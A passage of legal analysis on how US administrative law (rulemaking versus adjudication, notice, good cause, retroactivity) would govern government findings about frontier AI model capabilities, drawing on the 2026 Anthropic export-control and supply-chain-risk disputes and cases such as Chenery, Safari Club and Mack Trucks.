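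The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order's wording is somewhat unclear. Its literal meaning is that the director determines the threshold, but Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reads it as also letting the director decide whether a particular model qualifies. Setting a threshold looks like making a rule, while finding that Company A's model has crossed it looks like issuing an order.

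While participation is voluntary, a court would probably treat neither decision as a binding rule or a reviewable order. The definitions in section 551 are broad enough that a threshold might count as a statement of policy, and a finding about one model might count as a declaratory order. But courts normally review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a company whose model is "covered" has no new duties. Section 3(c) of the executive order disclaims any power to create mandatory licensing, and section 5(c) says nobody can enforce the order against the government. Even if the threshold became binding, the government could argue that the APA's exception for military functions exempted it from notice and comment.

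The answer would change if another agency attached consequences to the finding. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers note that the disclaimer in section 3(c) doesn't mention export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. If the NSA's director found that Company A's model was covered, and Commerce sent Company A a letter based on that finding, the company would have a binding restriction to challenge. But the finding would be classified, and the letter would be exempt from most of the APA. By using the two powers together, the government could make a mandatory capability determination with almost no procedure.

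Some critics think participation is already mandatory in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. Lutnick also wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

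The critics are probably right that OpenAI was under pressure, since it had just seen what happened to a competitor. But pressure alone is not a decision that a company can challenge in court, and OpenAI's agreement to the delay would make a challenge even harder.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Officials were still refusing to release information about it in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). As of early December 2026, the public knows the framework's outline from the executive order, but not the tests, the threshold or which models have crossed it.

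### The supply-chain-risk designation

The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. On 27 February Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the department to designate the company a "supply-chain risk", and he made the formal determination on 3 March. The designation arose from a dispute over contract terms and whether the department could trust the company, not from a finding about Claude's capabilities, which Hegseth had described to Anthropic as "exquisite" days earlier. It matters for capability determinations because two courts have since ruled on how the government may take this kind of action against an AI developer.

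Hegseth relied on two statutes, so there were two court cases. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the department should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond beforehand, because the department had shown no urgency. The department had been concerned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had no access to deployed models and could easily have explained this if asked.

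Judge Lin also found that the department had broken its own rules. The statute required a reasoned determination that no less intrusive measure would work, and the record contained only boilerplate. The regulations required a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic wrote it. The four-page assessment was dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Based on these failures and the government's changing explanations, the judge concluded that the designation was arbitrary and that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

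The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Anthropic had complained that the department skipped the advance notice that the statute normally requires. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held any error harmless because the department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision. The majority also held that the need to act quickly allowed notice and a response to come after the exclusion.

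Judge Henderson dissented over the meaning of the statute, not its procedure. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling exposes contractors to "procedural vulnerabilities". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November.

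The two courts disagreed about whether a chance to respond before the official acted could have made a difference. Judge Lin would not assume that it would have made none, while the appeals court thought the failure of a later response showed that it would have made none. Judge Lin's view seems more realistic, because an official who has announced a decision in public is less likely to reverse it, but the appeals court is the higher court. By analogy, an agency that restricted a model first and heard the developer promptly afterward would have some support for doing so, at least if it could show real urgency.

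### The two export controls compared

Since 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempted both of Commerce's actions, the differences between them came from the form the department chose and its own habits. BIS explained its rule publicly and invited comments from everyone. The talks in June 2026 involved the government, Anthropic and a few partners, although the letter affected many others. The European Union, for example, had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

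| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Publication in the Federal Register, four months before most duties applied. The department announced the withdrawal in a press release. | A private letter, with roughly 90 minutes to comply. |
| **Hearing** | No oral hearing. Anyone could send written comments after publication. | None beforehand. The company had almost daily private talks with officials afterward, while customers and rivals had no formal part. |
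| **Record** | A published explanation, open to public comment. | A category of risk and two legal grounds, with no supporting facts. The government has not published its evidence. |
| **Review** | No ordinary APA review. Constitutional claims and claims that the department exceeded the statute remained possible. BIS takes requests to change a regulation but no formal appeals against one. | The same limits in court, plus an appeal to the Under Secretary. A customer sued, and the department lifted the controls a week later. |

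## How far an agency may choose between the two forms

The Commerce Department could use a rule in 2025 and a letter in 2026 because Congress had authorized both and exempted both from the APA. Few agencies have such an exemption. Even without one, an agency that Congress has empowered to issue both rules and orders can usually choose between them. Courts rarely interfere unless the agency issues something that works as a rule and calls it an order.

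### Chenery and Bell Aerospace

The leading case began when the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, sought the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval to reorganize. While the Commission was considering the plans, the company's managers bought preferred stock that would have given them more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. They committed no fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases, but the Commission refused to let them convert the stock. In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected the Commission's reasons because they rested on court-made principles that didn't prohibit such purchases. The Commission then reached the same result, relying this time on the statute and its own experience. The managers argued that without a rule the Commission could forbid such profits only in future reorganizations.

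In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the Commission. The Court thought agencies should make new policy by rule "as much as possible", but refused to require it. An agency may face a problem it could not have foreseen, know too little about the problem to write a good rule, or find that the cases vary too much for any rule to cover. The choice therefore "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". The Commission also had to grant or refuse the application before it, whether or not it had a rule. An agency that approved models before release would be in the same position if Company A applied before the agency had written anything about automated AI research.

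All three of the Court's reasons would fit a new AI agency well, though less well once it had tested twenty models on the same 40 tasks. But an agency doesn't seem to lose the choice between rule and order as it gains experience. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court let the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which runs union elections, keep deciding case by case which employees counted as managers, even though it had been doing so since the 1940s. A lower court had held that the Board needed a rule before it could find that a company's buyers, the staff who purchase its supplies, were not managers, because the Board's earlier decisions suggested that they were. The justices disagreed. They doubted that a general standard would be much use, because there were probably hundreds of thousands of buyers, with duties that varied widely between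 companies.

That reasoning supports case-by-case findings about safeguards, which also differ from one developer to another. It gives less support to setting the threshold case by case, because an agency can test every model on the same 40 tasks.

*Bell Aerospace* also said a court could still find that an agency had abused its discretion by avoiding a rule. The justices mentioned that the Board was not imposing fines or damages, or new liability for past actions taken in good-faith reliance on its statements. If an AI agency told developers that the threshold was 25 tasks, then applied a threshold of 20 in Company A's case and fined it for the months in which it had not complied, Company A would have a much better argument than the buyers' employer had.

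Lawson and Postell (2024) think that lawyers have seriously overread *Chenery*. They point out that only four justices supported the opinion, and they argue that agencies' power to make law by deciding cases raises serious constitutional questions that justify a strong presumption against it. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, an agency would need much clearer authority from Congress before it could set the threshold in Company A's case. For now, the lower courts apply the usual reading.

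### Wyman-Gordon and Ford Motor

An agency can face a challenge if it announces a general command while deciding a case but does not apply it to the parties. In *Excelsior Underwear* (1966), unions that had lost elections at two companies complained that the employers had refused to give them lists of employees. The NLRB invited selected employer groups and unions to comment, then announced that employers would have to file the names and addresses of eligible voters within seven days after the Board ordered or approved an election. The requirement applied only to elections ordered or approved more than 30 days after the decision, so it did not cover the two companies. When the Board later ordered a company called Wyman-Gordon to supply a list, the company refused.

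The Supreme Court decided *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969) without a majority opinion. Justice Fortas and three others thought *Excelsior* was an unlawful attempt to make a rule without notice and comment. They still voted to make Wyman-Gordon comply, because the Board had directly ordered the company, in its own case, to supply the list. Justice Black and two others thought *Excelsior* was ordinary adjudication. Justices Douglas and Harlan thought the *Excelsior* requirement was invalid and would have refused to enforce the order that relied on it. The Board therefore won by seven votes to two, although six justices believed it had made a rule improperly.

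Harlan complained that this result left the APA's rulemaking requirements "completely trivialized", since an agency could announce an invalid rule and then order companies to follow it one at a time. The complaint was reasonable. Suppose an AI agency excused Company A but declared in the same decision that, from 1 July, every developer whose model completed 20 tasks must carry out the Act's duties. Company B could lawfully ignore the declaration only until the agency ordered it to comply.

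The safer course would be to apply the threshold to Company A as well. Black thought this put agencies in an awkward position, because an agency that wanted to spare the first company would have to either start again with a rulemaking or impose the new requirement on that company anyway. Giving Company A a few extra months to comply would probably avoid the problem, since the order would still bind it.

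The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went much further in *Ford Motor Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1982). Francis Ford, an Oregon car dealer, credited customers with only the wholesale value of the cars it repossessed, charged them for overhead and lost profits, and kept any surplus when it resold the cars at retail. The FTC ordered it to stop, but Judge Goodwin, writing for the court, vacated the order. The dealer's practices were common in the industry, 49 states had nearly the same law on repossession, and the FTC had attached a summary of its decision, apparently to advise other dealers. The court held that the agency had to use rulemaking because its order changed the law and would apply widely.

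Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out almost any first order about a frontier model. An order adopting the 20-task threshold would make new policy, and every other developer would read it. But the decision is an outlier. Judge Reinhardt, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, argued that the decision could not be reconciled with *Chenery*, *Bell Aerospace* or an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. He suggested that colleagues might be reading it more narrowly, as a ruling against an agency that used a case to impose a rule it had proposed but not finished. On that reading, an AI agency should avoid imposing a 20-task threshold by order while it is still taking comments on a proposed rule with the same threshold.

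The Kill Switch bill and the FRONTIER Act would both send challenges to federal courts in Washington, D.C., where *Ford Motor* is not binding. *Ford Motor* would matter more under a statute that let a California developer sue in its home state.

### Courts look at what a finding does

An agency can choose which procedure to follow, but it can't avoid notice and comment by calling a rule an order. A dispute over elephant trophies shows how courts distinguish rules from orders. A federal regulation lets hunters import the trophies only if the US Fish and Wildlife Service determines that killing the animal "will enhance the survival of the species". In April 2014 the Service announced in a press release that it could not make that finding for Zimbabwe. Surveys suggested that the country's elephant population had fallen from 84,416 in 2007 to 47,366 in 2012, but the Service relied mainly on the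 lack of recent data. It made similar findings in July 2014 and March 2015.

The Service argued that its findings were informal adjudications because they merely applied an existing standard to the facts. Judge Edwards, writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in *Safari Club International v. Zinke* (2017) that they were rules. The findings covered every potential import of a Zimbabwean elephant trophy, settled no dispute between particular parties, and would affect hunters only when they later tried to import a trophy. Applying an existing standard did not make the findings adjudications, because the APA's definition of a rule includes statements that "implement" law.

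The Ninth Circuit had reasoned similarly about evictions. In 1991 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) told the governor of Washington that the state's court procedures for evicting tenants met HUD's standard of due process. This finding let public housing authorities evict tenants accused of certain crimes without first giving them a grievance hearing. HUD argued that it had only compared one state's procedures with a list. In *Yesler Terrace Community Council v. Cisneros* (1994), Judge Canby answered that the effect of a decision matters more than the form of the proceeding. HUD's finding was about the state's courts but had no effect on the state. It was a rule because it took a right away from a large group of tenants whom nobody could yet identify.

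The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Neustar v. FCC* (2017), which concerned a choice between two companies. The FCC had picked Telcordia to replace Neustar as administrator of the system that lets people keep their phone numbers when they change carriers. Neustar argued that the selection required notice and comment. The court held that the selection was adjudication, because the FCC had applied existing rules to particular bidders and facts specific to them, such as whether Telcordia could be neutral while owned by the equipment maker Ericsson. The order was not a rule even though the FCC had invited public comment and the choice could affect other companies.

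These decisions use three tests:

- whether the finding covers an open class or a named party;
- whether it takes effect only in later cases or at once;
- whether it rests on general facts or on facts about one case.

Of these tests, whom the finding binds seems to matter most. In *Safari Club*, the court relied partly on the future effect of the elephant findings. But earlier that year, in *Neustar*, the same court had rejected the argument that an order must be retroactive, since agencies regularly grant licenses that affect only the future. Almost every capability determination would change what a developer must do from then on, so timing probably won't decide many cases. The kind of facts isn't conclusive either, because the number of elephants in Zimbabwe is a fairly specific fact.

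### Four versions of the finding

No court has classified a capability determination, so applying these tests to the invented statute is inference by analogy.

| Finding | Whom it binds | When it takes effect | Facts behind it | Likely form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's model completed 23 tasks, so the Act's duties apply to it. | Company A | At once | One model's test results | Order |
| Any model that completes at least 20 tasks can automate AI research. | Every developer, present and future | When a model reaches 20 | General | Rule |
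| The 40-task test is the correct way to measure this ability. | Every developer, if officials must use the test | When officials test a model | Evidence about one test | Rule, possibly exempt from notice and comment |
| The duties apply to any model that completes more than 22 tasks, which only Company A's does today. | An open class with one member | At once for Company A, later for others | General | Rule |

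The finding about Company A's model resembles the approval in *National Biodiesel Board v. EPA* (2016), which Edwards distinguished from the elephant findings. In that case, the EPA approved one Argentine association's plan for complying with the agency's biofuel rules. The approval was an order because anyone else who wanted the same treatment had to apply separately. Edwards wrote that the case would have been quite different if the EPA had issued a press release that bound it to approve all future applications from Argentine producers. Similarly, a finding that Company A's model is above the threshold does not bind Company B, even if Company B can guess what will happen to its own model.

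The finding about the test method is closest to HUD's. An agency might check the 40-task test against a list of scientific requirements and conclude that it is valid, much as HUD checked the state's procedures against its own list. But the agency's finding would affect developers whose models it tested later. If officials had to use the test and accept its results, a court would probably call the finding a rule and require notice and comment. If officials could still use other tests and decide how much weight to give the results, the finding might be exempt from notice and comment as a policy statement or a procedural rule. An agency could also make the method part of its order about Company A by describing and defending the test there.

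A general standard that currently covers only one company is harder to classify. In *Safari Club*, the D.C. Circuit relied on two cases about property in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged the owners of property along particular streets. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a state board had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city. The D.C. Circuit described the owners in the second case as an "open class". A standard covering any model that completes more than 22 tasks also creates an open class, because Company B could enter it next month. That should make the standard a rule, even if Company A is alone in the class when it takes effect. However, none of these decisions involved a class with a single member.

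The answer could change if nobody else could ever join the class. Suppose the agency limited the rule to models released before 1 June that had completed more than 22 tasks in its May tests. Only Company A's model would ever qualify, so the rule would have the same effect as the one-sentence regulation described earlier, which names that model. A court that looked at the effect would have good reason to call either one an order. The agency could reply that the APA allows rules of "particular applicability", as the Tenth Circuit accepted in *Anaconda* for a proposed regulation aimed at one company. The label doesn't settle whether Company A is owed a hearing.

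### Wages and White Lion

An agency that decides enough cases the same way can create something very like a rule. Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new e-cigarettes. In 2021 the FDA denied more than a million applications for flavored products, according to the National Law Review (2025). Applicants complained that the agency had changed what evidence it wanted after they applied. The full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed and called this a "surprise switcheroo". The court also suggested that the FDA had imposed a de facto ban on flavored products through mass adjudication, and that such a ban would have required notice and comment, according to Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*.

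The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that decision in April 2025. It held that the Fifth Circuit was wrong to set aside the denials as arbitrary and capricious and had used the wrong standard to decide whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans was harmless (SCOTUSblog, *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*).

The Court did not decide whether either the tobacco statute or the APA required the FDA to set its standards of evidence by rule. Casemine's *Clarifying Agency Policy Shifts and Harmless-Error Review Under the APA* explains that the justices left the question open because the parties had not fully briefed it. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposes making policy through individual cases, reads the decision the same way in *Regulation by Adjudication*.

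The case therefore gives weak support to an AI agency that wants to develop its evidence requirements while deciding applications. If the agency refused ten models in a row because each developer had submitted only one test run, it could rely on *Chenery* to defend the practice, but the tenth developer could still argue that the agency had in effect adopted a rule requiring several runs.

### When Congress has made the choice

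A statute can require one form, but courts read such requirements closely. Neustar pointed out that Congress had told the FCC to "establish regulations to implement" the part of the law under which the FCC chose the administrator. The D.C. Circuit held that regulations on how to choose an administrator were enough, and that the FCC could make the actual choice by order.

HUD's statute was more specific. It required notice-and-comment rulemaking to define due process but did not specify how HUD should decide whether a particular state met the definition. HUD argued that Congress had meant to free those decisions from notice and comment. Canby thought Congress had left the matter to HUD's own regulations, which required notice and comment for all substantive rules, even on subjects that the APA exempts. An agency can therefore limit its own choice by adopting regulations that require more procedure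 than Congress does.

The pending AI bills would settle much of this in advance. Under Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the regulations themselves would have to designate the covered models and developers, so the Secretary of Commerce would have trouble using *Neustar* to justify designating Company A by order. The Kill Switch bill and the FRONTIER Act would both use rules to change coverage and orders to handle emergencies. Licensing decisions are orders by definition, so the Fish and Wildlife Service might have had a better case if it had made its findings while deciding import permits. But it never argued that the findings were licensing decisions.

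### What happens after the wrong choice

An agency can be right about the facts and still lose because it chose the wrong form. In *Safari Club*, the D.C. Circuit rejected the hunters' claim that the elephant findings were arbitrary but sent the case back so that the Service could begin rulemaking. The Service argued that skipping notice and comment had done no harm, and that it had effectively complied by publishing notice of its first finding in the Federal Register in May 2014. The court answered that the notice had not invited public comment. It relied on *Sugar Cane Growers Cooperative v. Veneman* (2002), in which the Agriculture Department had contacted the sugar industry about a dozen times before starting a payment program without notice and comment. A complete failure to follow the procedure is not harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect, and the challenger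 need not show what new arguments it would have made.

By analogy, if an ordinary agency adopted a threshold for every developer, talks like those between Anthropic and the government in June 2026 could not replace notice and comment. A court would probably set the threshold aside even if officials had privately consulted all the leading companies.

But the hunters waited more than three and a half years after the first finding for this ruling, and the Service then found an easier way to proceed. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Friends of Animals v. Zinke*, it withdrew a number of similar findings that had also skipped notice and comment, and announced that it would decide such matters case by case. The D.C. Circuit (2020) let it do both. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the court reasoned that an agency doesn't need notice and comment to repeal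 a "non-rule rule" that never went through the procedure. An AI agency that lost a case over an improperly issued threshold could probably also withdraw it and send Company A an order the next day. Company B would then be free of the duties until the agency tested its model.

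## Notice of what is coming and of what the government has found

An agency that withdraws a threshold and sends Company A an order instead also changes who gets a warning. When the agency proposes a rule, it tells every developer that it intends to set the threshold at 20 tasks, but it need not tell Company A that officials have tested its model. When it issues an order, it must eventually tell Company A what the officials found, but it need not warn anyone else. Lawyers call both of these notice, but a company uses notice of the threshold to plan its next training run and notice of the findings to dispute the evidence.

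### The published proposal

Section 553 of the APA requires an agency to publish its proposal in the Federal Register, along with its legal authority and either the terms of the rule or a description of the issues. Courts expect some detail. In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), Judge Brown quotes an earlier decision that a notice must describe the alternatives "with reasonable specificity", because people otherwise won't know what to comment on. An announcement only that the agency was thinking about thresholds for automated AI research would probably fail this requirement. The agency would have to describe the 40 tasks, the test conditions and the line of 20, along with the main studies behind them.

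An agency can change its proposal in response to comments, but the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of what it proposed. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Supreme Court asked whether the change was reasonably foreseeable. If the agency proposed a threshold of 20 tasks and asked whether it should be anywhere between 15 and 25, a court should uphold a final threshold of 17. If the agency proposed 20 tasks and then adopted a threshold based on computing power, it would almost certainly have to publish a new proposal.

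A final rule normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication. The Congressional Review Act extends this to 60 days for rules with large economic effects. To apply a threshold from 1 July, the agency would have to publish it by 1 June, or by 2 May if the longer period applied.

Developers with good lawyers would usually hear about a planned rule long before it is published. Agencies publish an agenda of planned rules twice a year, and the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs publicly lists significant rules while it reviews them. Orders don't go through this review, so they don't produce these early signs.

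### Good cause, and a sudden jump in capability

An agency can skip notice and comment if it has good cause to find them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It can also skip the 30-day delay for good cause, but *American Federation of Government Emp., AFL CIO v. Block*, a 1981 decision about poultry inspection, treats the two requirements separately, so an agency that wants to skip both should justify each one.

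*Mack Trucks* shows how strict the courts can be. In January 2012 the EPA issued an interim rule, without notice, that let manufacturers pay $1,919 per engine to sell truck engines that exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides. Any manufacturer could in theory use the rule, but the EPA wrote it for Navistar, which had chosen a technology that didn't meet the limit and was running out of the emission credits that kept its engines legal. Navistar's competitors, which had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a technology that met the limit, sued.

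The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down. Brown found no emergency except the one "facing Navistar's bottom line". The court did not excuse the rule for being temporary, because agencies could then issue interim rules whenever they had a plausible reason. Navistar argued that its competitors already knew what was coming, but the EPA had only asked them for information. It had not shown them a draft or told them how large the penalty would be.

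The EPA then went through notice and comment but lost again in 2013, when the D.C. Circuit held that the agency hadn't warned competitors in its proposal that it might change its test for when such penalties were available.

Courts do accept real emergencies. Brown's examples are an imminent threat to aircraft, a safety investigation showing that a new rule must take effect immediately, and a rule that could save miners' lives after an explosion. The Supreme Court was fairly generous in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), which concerned a rule requiring health-care workers to be vaccinated. It accepted the government's finding that acting before the winter flu season would significantly reduce COVID-19 infections and deaths, even though the agency had taken two months to write the rule.

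No court has decided whether a sudden jump in an AI model's capability is good cause. By analogy, a jump could help establish good cause, but it probably wouldn't be enough by itself. Suppose the best model completed 12 of the 40 tasks in May and a new one completes 31 in June. That result is important evidence about the pace of AI research, but it doesn't show that anyone is about to be harmed. If the agency also found that the new model can break into hospital networks, and that three developers plan to release similar models within weeks, the situation would be much closer to the threat to aircraft.

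The agency would need evidence of the danger as well as the capability. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit rejected an emergency rule meant to protect a fund that pays for telephone services for deaf people. The court held that it owed no deference to the FCC's claim of good cause, and it found too little evidence that the fund was about to run short.

An agency that had seen scores rise for a year would also have trouble explaining why it had never proposed a rule. If only Company A had such a model, a judge might reasonably ask why an order wouldn't be enough.

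### Military and foreign affairs

The Congressional Research Service (2016) lists several other exemptions from section 553. The most relevant one covers rules to the extent that they involve a "military or foreign affairs function". Where it applies, the agency doesn't have to follow any of the section, including the 30-day delay, or show urgency. But the APA has no general exemption for national security, and courts have not treated "national security" as equivalent to "military or foreign affairs function".

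In *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary* (1995), the Energy Department claimed the military exemption for a rule affecting a contractor's civilian guards at the Nevada nuclear test site. The Ninth Circuit held that the guards were not performing a military function, even though the government tested nuclear weapons there. The exemption would be harder to defend for a rule about commercial AI developers, even if the military was worried about their models.

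The Second Circuit deferred more to the government in *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008). After the attacks of September 2001, the Justice Department required men from certain countries, most with Muslim majorities, to register with immigration officials. The court accepted the foreign-affairs exemption because public rulemaking could have revealed intelligence, damaged relations with those countries and slowed the government down. An AI agency could make a similar argument for a rule on which foreign nationals may use a model, or for a threshold based on intelligence about Chinese laboratories. Its argument would be much weaker for an ordinary threshold that applied to American companies selling to American customers.

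### Telling one company what officials found

An agency making an order doesn't have to publish a proposal. The APA has three provisions on what the agency must tell the company, but together they require little disclosure under the invented statute.

In a formal adjudication, section 554(b) entitles a company to timely notice of the hearing, the agency's legal authority, and the "matters of fact and law asserted". The notice would have to include the score of 23. But the finding about Company A would probably come from informal adjudication, where section 554 doesn't apply.

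Section 555(e) also covers informal proceedings. An agency that denies a written request must promptly tell the applicant and briefly state its grounds, unless the denial is self-explanatory or confirms an earlier one. So if Company A asked the agency in writing to confirm that its model was below the threshold, the agency would have to give a reason for refusing. Company A couldn't rely on section 555(e) if the agency acted on its own initiative, because there would be no request to deny, so a cautious developer might do well to make one.

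The Constitution sometimes requires notice when the statute doesn't. Hesai, a Chinese company, makes laser sensors for self-driving cars. The Defense Department put it on a list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024, under a statute that doesn't expressly require any notice. While Hesai's lawsuit was pending, the department took it off the list and immediately put it back, relying on evidence the company hadn't seen. Judge Garcia held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that due process entitled Hesai to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before the decision became final.

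The department argued that companies with advance notice might hide their ties to foreign governments. Garcia accepted that officials can sometimes delay notice for such reasons, but required them to make a "particularized" showing. The department couldn't explain why Hesai, which already knew it was a target, would start hiding its ties.

Hesai had a protected interest because the listing damaged its reputation and also barred it from certain government contracts and funding. Company A might have trouble showing damage to its reputation, because an official finding that its model can do the work of AI researchers would probably make the company look good. A finding that the model is too dangerous to release would be more likely to hurt its reputation.

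Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that a company can know it is in trouble without having this kind of notice. Anthropic knew for months that officials disliked its contract terms, but according to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), it learned the factual basis for the supply-chain-risk designation only after it sued. The government later filed its whole record on the court's public docket, so secrecy was a weak reason for not disclosing that basis earlier.

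The department made its other designation, under the 2018 procurement statute, without the advance notice, which Lawfare explains is normally 30 days. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received a notice on 4 March, 15 days before the determination. In an April order, the judges called the question of what is urgent enough for shortened procedures novel and difficult (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

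The judges sided with the department in September, less than six weeks after other judges on the same court decided *Hesai*. The full court may take up the disagreement. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

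### The warning before a license is withdrawn

Companies that hold a license get more protection. Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend, revoke or otherwise withdraw a license, it must normally tell the company in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action and give it a chance to show that it complies or to start complying (section 558(c), in the text at the National Archives). A company that applies in time to renew a license for a continuing activity also keeps the old one until the agency decides.

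Suppose Company A had a license to sell its model on condition that the model completed fewer than 20 tasks. If the agency found that the model completed 23, it would have to tell Company A in writing before starting to revoke the license. Company A could respond with its own test result of 18, or limit the model until it passed. An AI agency could also follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gives a similar warning to companies licensed to handle nuclear material even when it only wants to modify a license.

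An agency doesn't have to give this warning if the company acted willfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". If Company A's model were already helping people attack hospitals, the agency could suspend the license at once. "Interest" is broad enough to cover much weaker cases, so an agency relying on it should at least explain in the order why it couldn't wait.

Section 558(c) would not protect a developer that never needed a license, and an order under the Kill Switch bill would usually stop a model that the company had been free to sell until then. The FRONTIER Act fills this gap with the warning in its emergency procedure. Neither protection applies to export licenses, because their exemption from the APA also covers section 558.

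### A model trained before the line existed

Suppose Company A finished training its model in March and began selling it on 1 April. On 1 July the agency sets the threshold at 20 tasks for the first time.

If the government makes its finding by rule, it can't apply the rule retroactively unless Congress has expressly given it that power. The Supreme Court held this in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). In 1981 the Department of Health and Human Services had changed the way it used hospital wages to limit Medicare payments, and a court struck the change down because the department had skipped notice and comment. The department then followed the procedure, reissued the rule in 1984, and applied it to the earlier period, which would have required seven hospitals to return more than $2 million.

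Likewise, an AI agency that lost a case about good cause could take comments and reissue the threshold, but it couldn't impose duties for the months in between.

Scalia, by then a justice, wrote separately that a rule changing the future value of something a person has already done is not retroactive in the forbidden sense, though a court can still strike it down if it is unreasonable. A rule requiring developers to report incidents starting 1 July would therefore bind Company A, even though it paid for training before it knew about the duty. A rule penalizing Company A for not filing a safety plan before it started training would be unlawful without express authority, because the company could no longer comply.

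Orders have no such general ban. An agency deciding a case can usually apply its new policy to the conduct in front of it, as the SEC did in *Chenery*. In *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. NLRB* (1972), the D.C. Circuit listed five things to weigh when a company objects:

- whether this is the first case of its kind;
- whether the agency is departing abruptly from settled practice or filling a gap;
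- how far the company relied on the old standard;
- how heavy a burden the order imposes;
- how much the statute's purpose would gain from applying the new policy anyway.

The court refused to hold an employer to a policy on rehiring strikers that the NLRB had adopted after the employer acted.

This matters little if the order to Company A imposes duties only from 1 July. But suppose the agency finds that the statute has covered the model since 1 April and fines Company A $2 million a day, the maximum in Moran's bill. The fine for the 91 days to the end of June would be $182 million. In its favor, the agency could say that this is the first such case and that it is filling a gap. It also helps the agency that Company A relied only on its own score of 18, since the agency hadn't announced any earlier standard. Against the agency, the fine is very large, and punishing the company for those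 three months would do little to make the model safer now.

*General Electric v. EPA* (1995) would probably decide the matter in Company A's favor. The EPA had fined General Electric $25,000 for distilling solvent contaminated with toxic chemicals from old electrical transformers. The company did this to reuse some of the solvent before burning the rest, but the EPA said the regulations didn't allow it. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reading but threw out the fine, because a company can be punished only if it could have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. Different parts of the EPA had disagreed about what the regulations meant.

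Before July, Company A had only the statute's phrase about automating AI research. It couldn't have worked out from this that the threshold was 20 tasks, or that the agency's tools and time limits would apply. From July it would know both. But if the agency kept the tasks secret, Company A still couldn't know its next model's score until officials tested it, so it would have a good argument against any fine for the period before officials told the company the result.

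### What rivals, customers and the public learn

| | Rule | Order to Company A |
|---|---|---|
| **Company B** | A published proposal, a chance to comment, and normally at least 30 days to prepare. | No advance notice. It can read the order afterward if the agency releases it. |
| **Company A's customers** | The same publication, which may not tell them whether the model they use is above the line. | Usually nothing directly from the agency. The Kill Switch bill would make the company warn its users as far as practicable. |
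| **The public** | The proposal, and a final rule with an explanation. | At most the final order, without classified material or trade secrets. |

A regulation published in the Federal Register binds even people who never read it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that publication there bound an Idaho wheat farmer to a regulation he hadn't seen.

Customers are in a worse position when the government acts against one company. When Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic, the contractors had received no formal warning and had no part in the decision. Several law firms explained to their clients what the announcement might mean and, as the Northern District of California noted, suggested that contractors might be wise to reconsider their relationship with the company.

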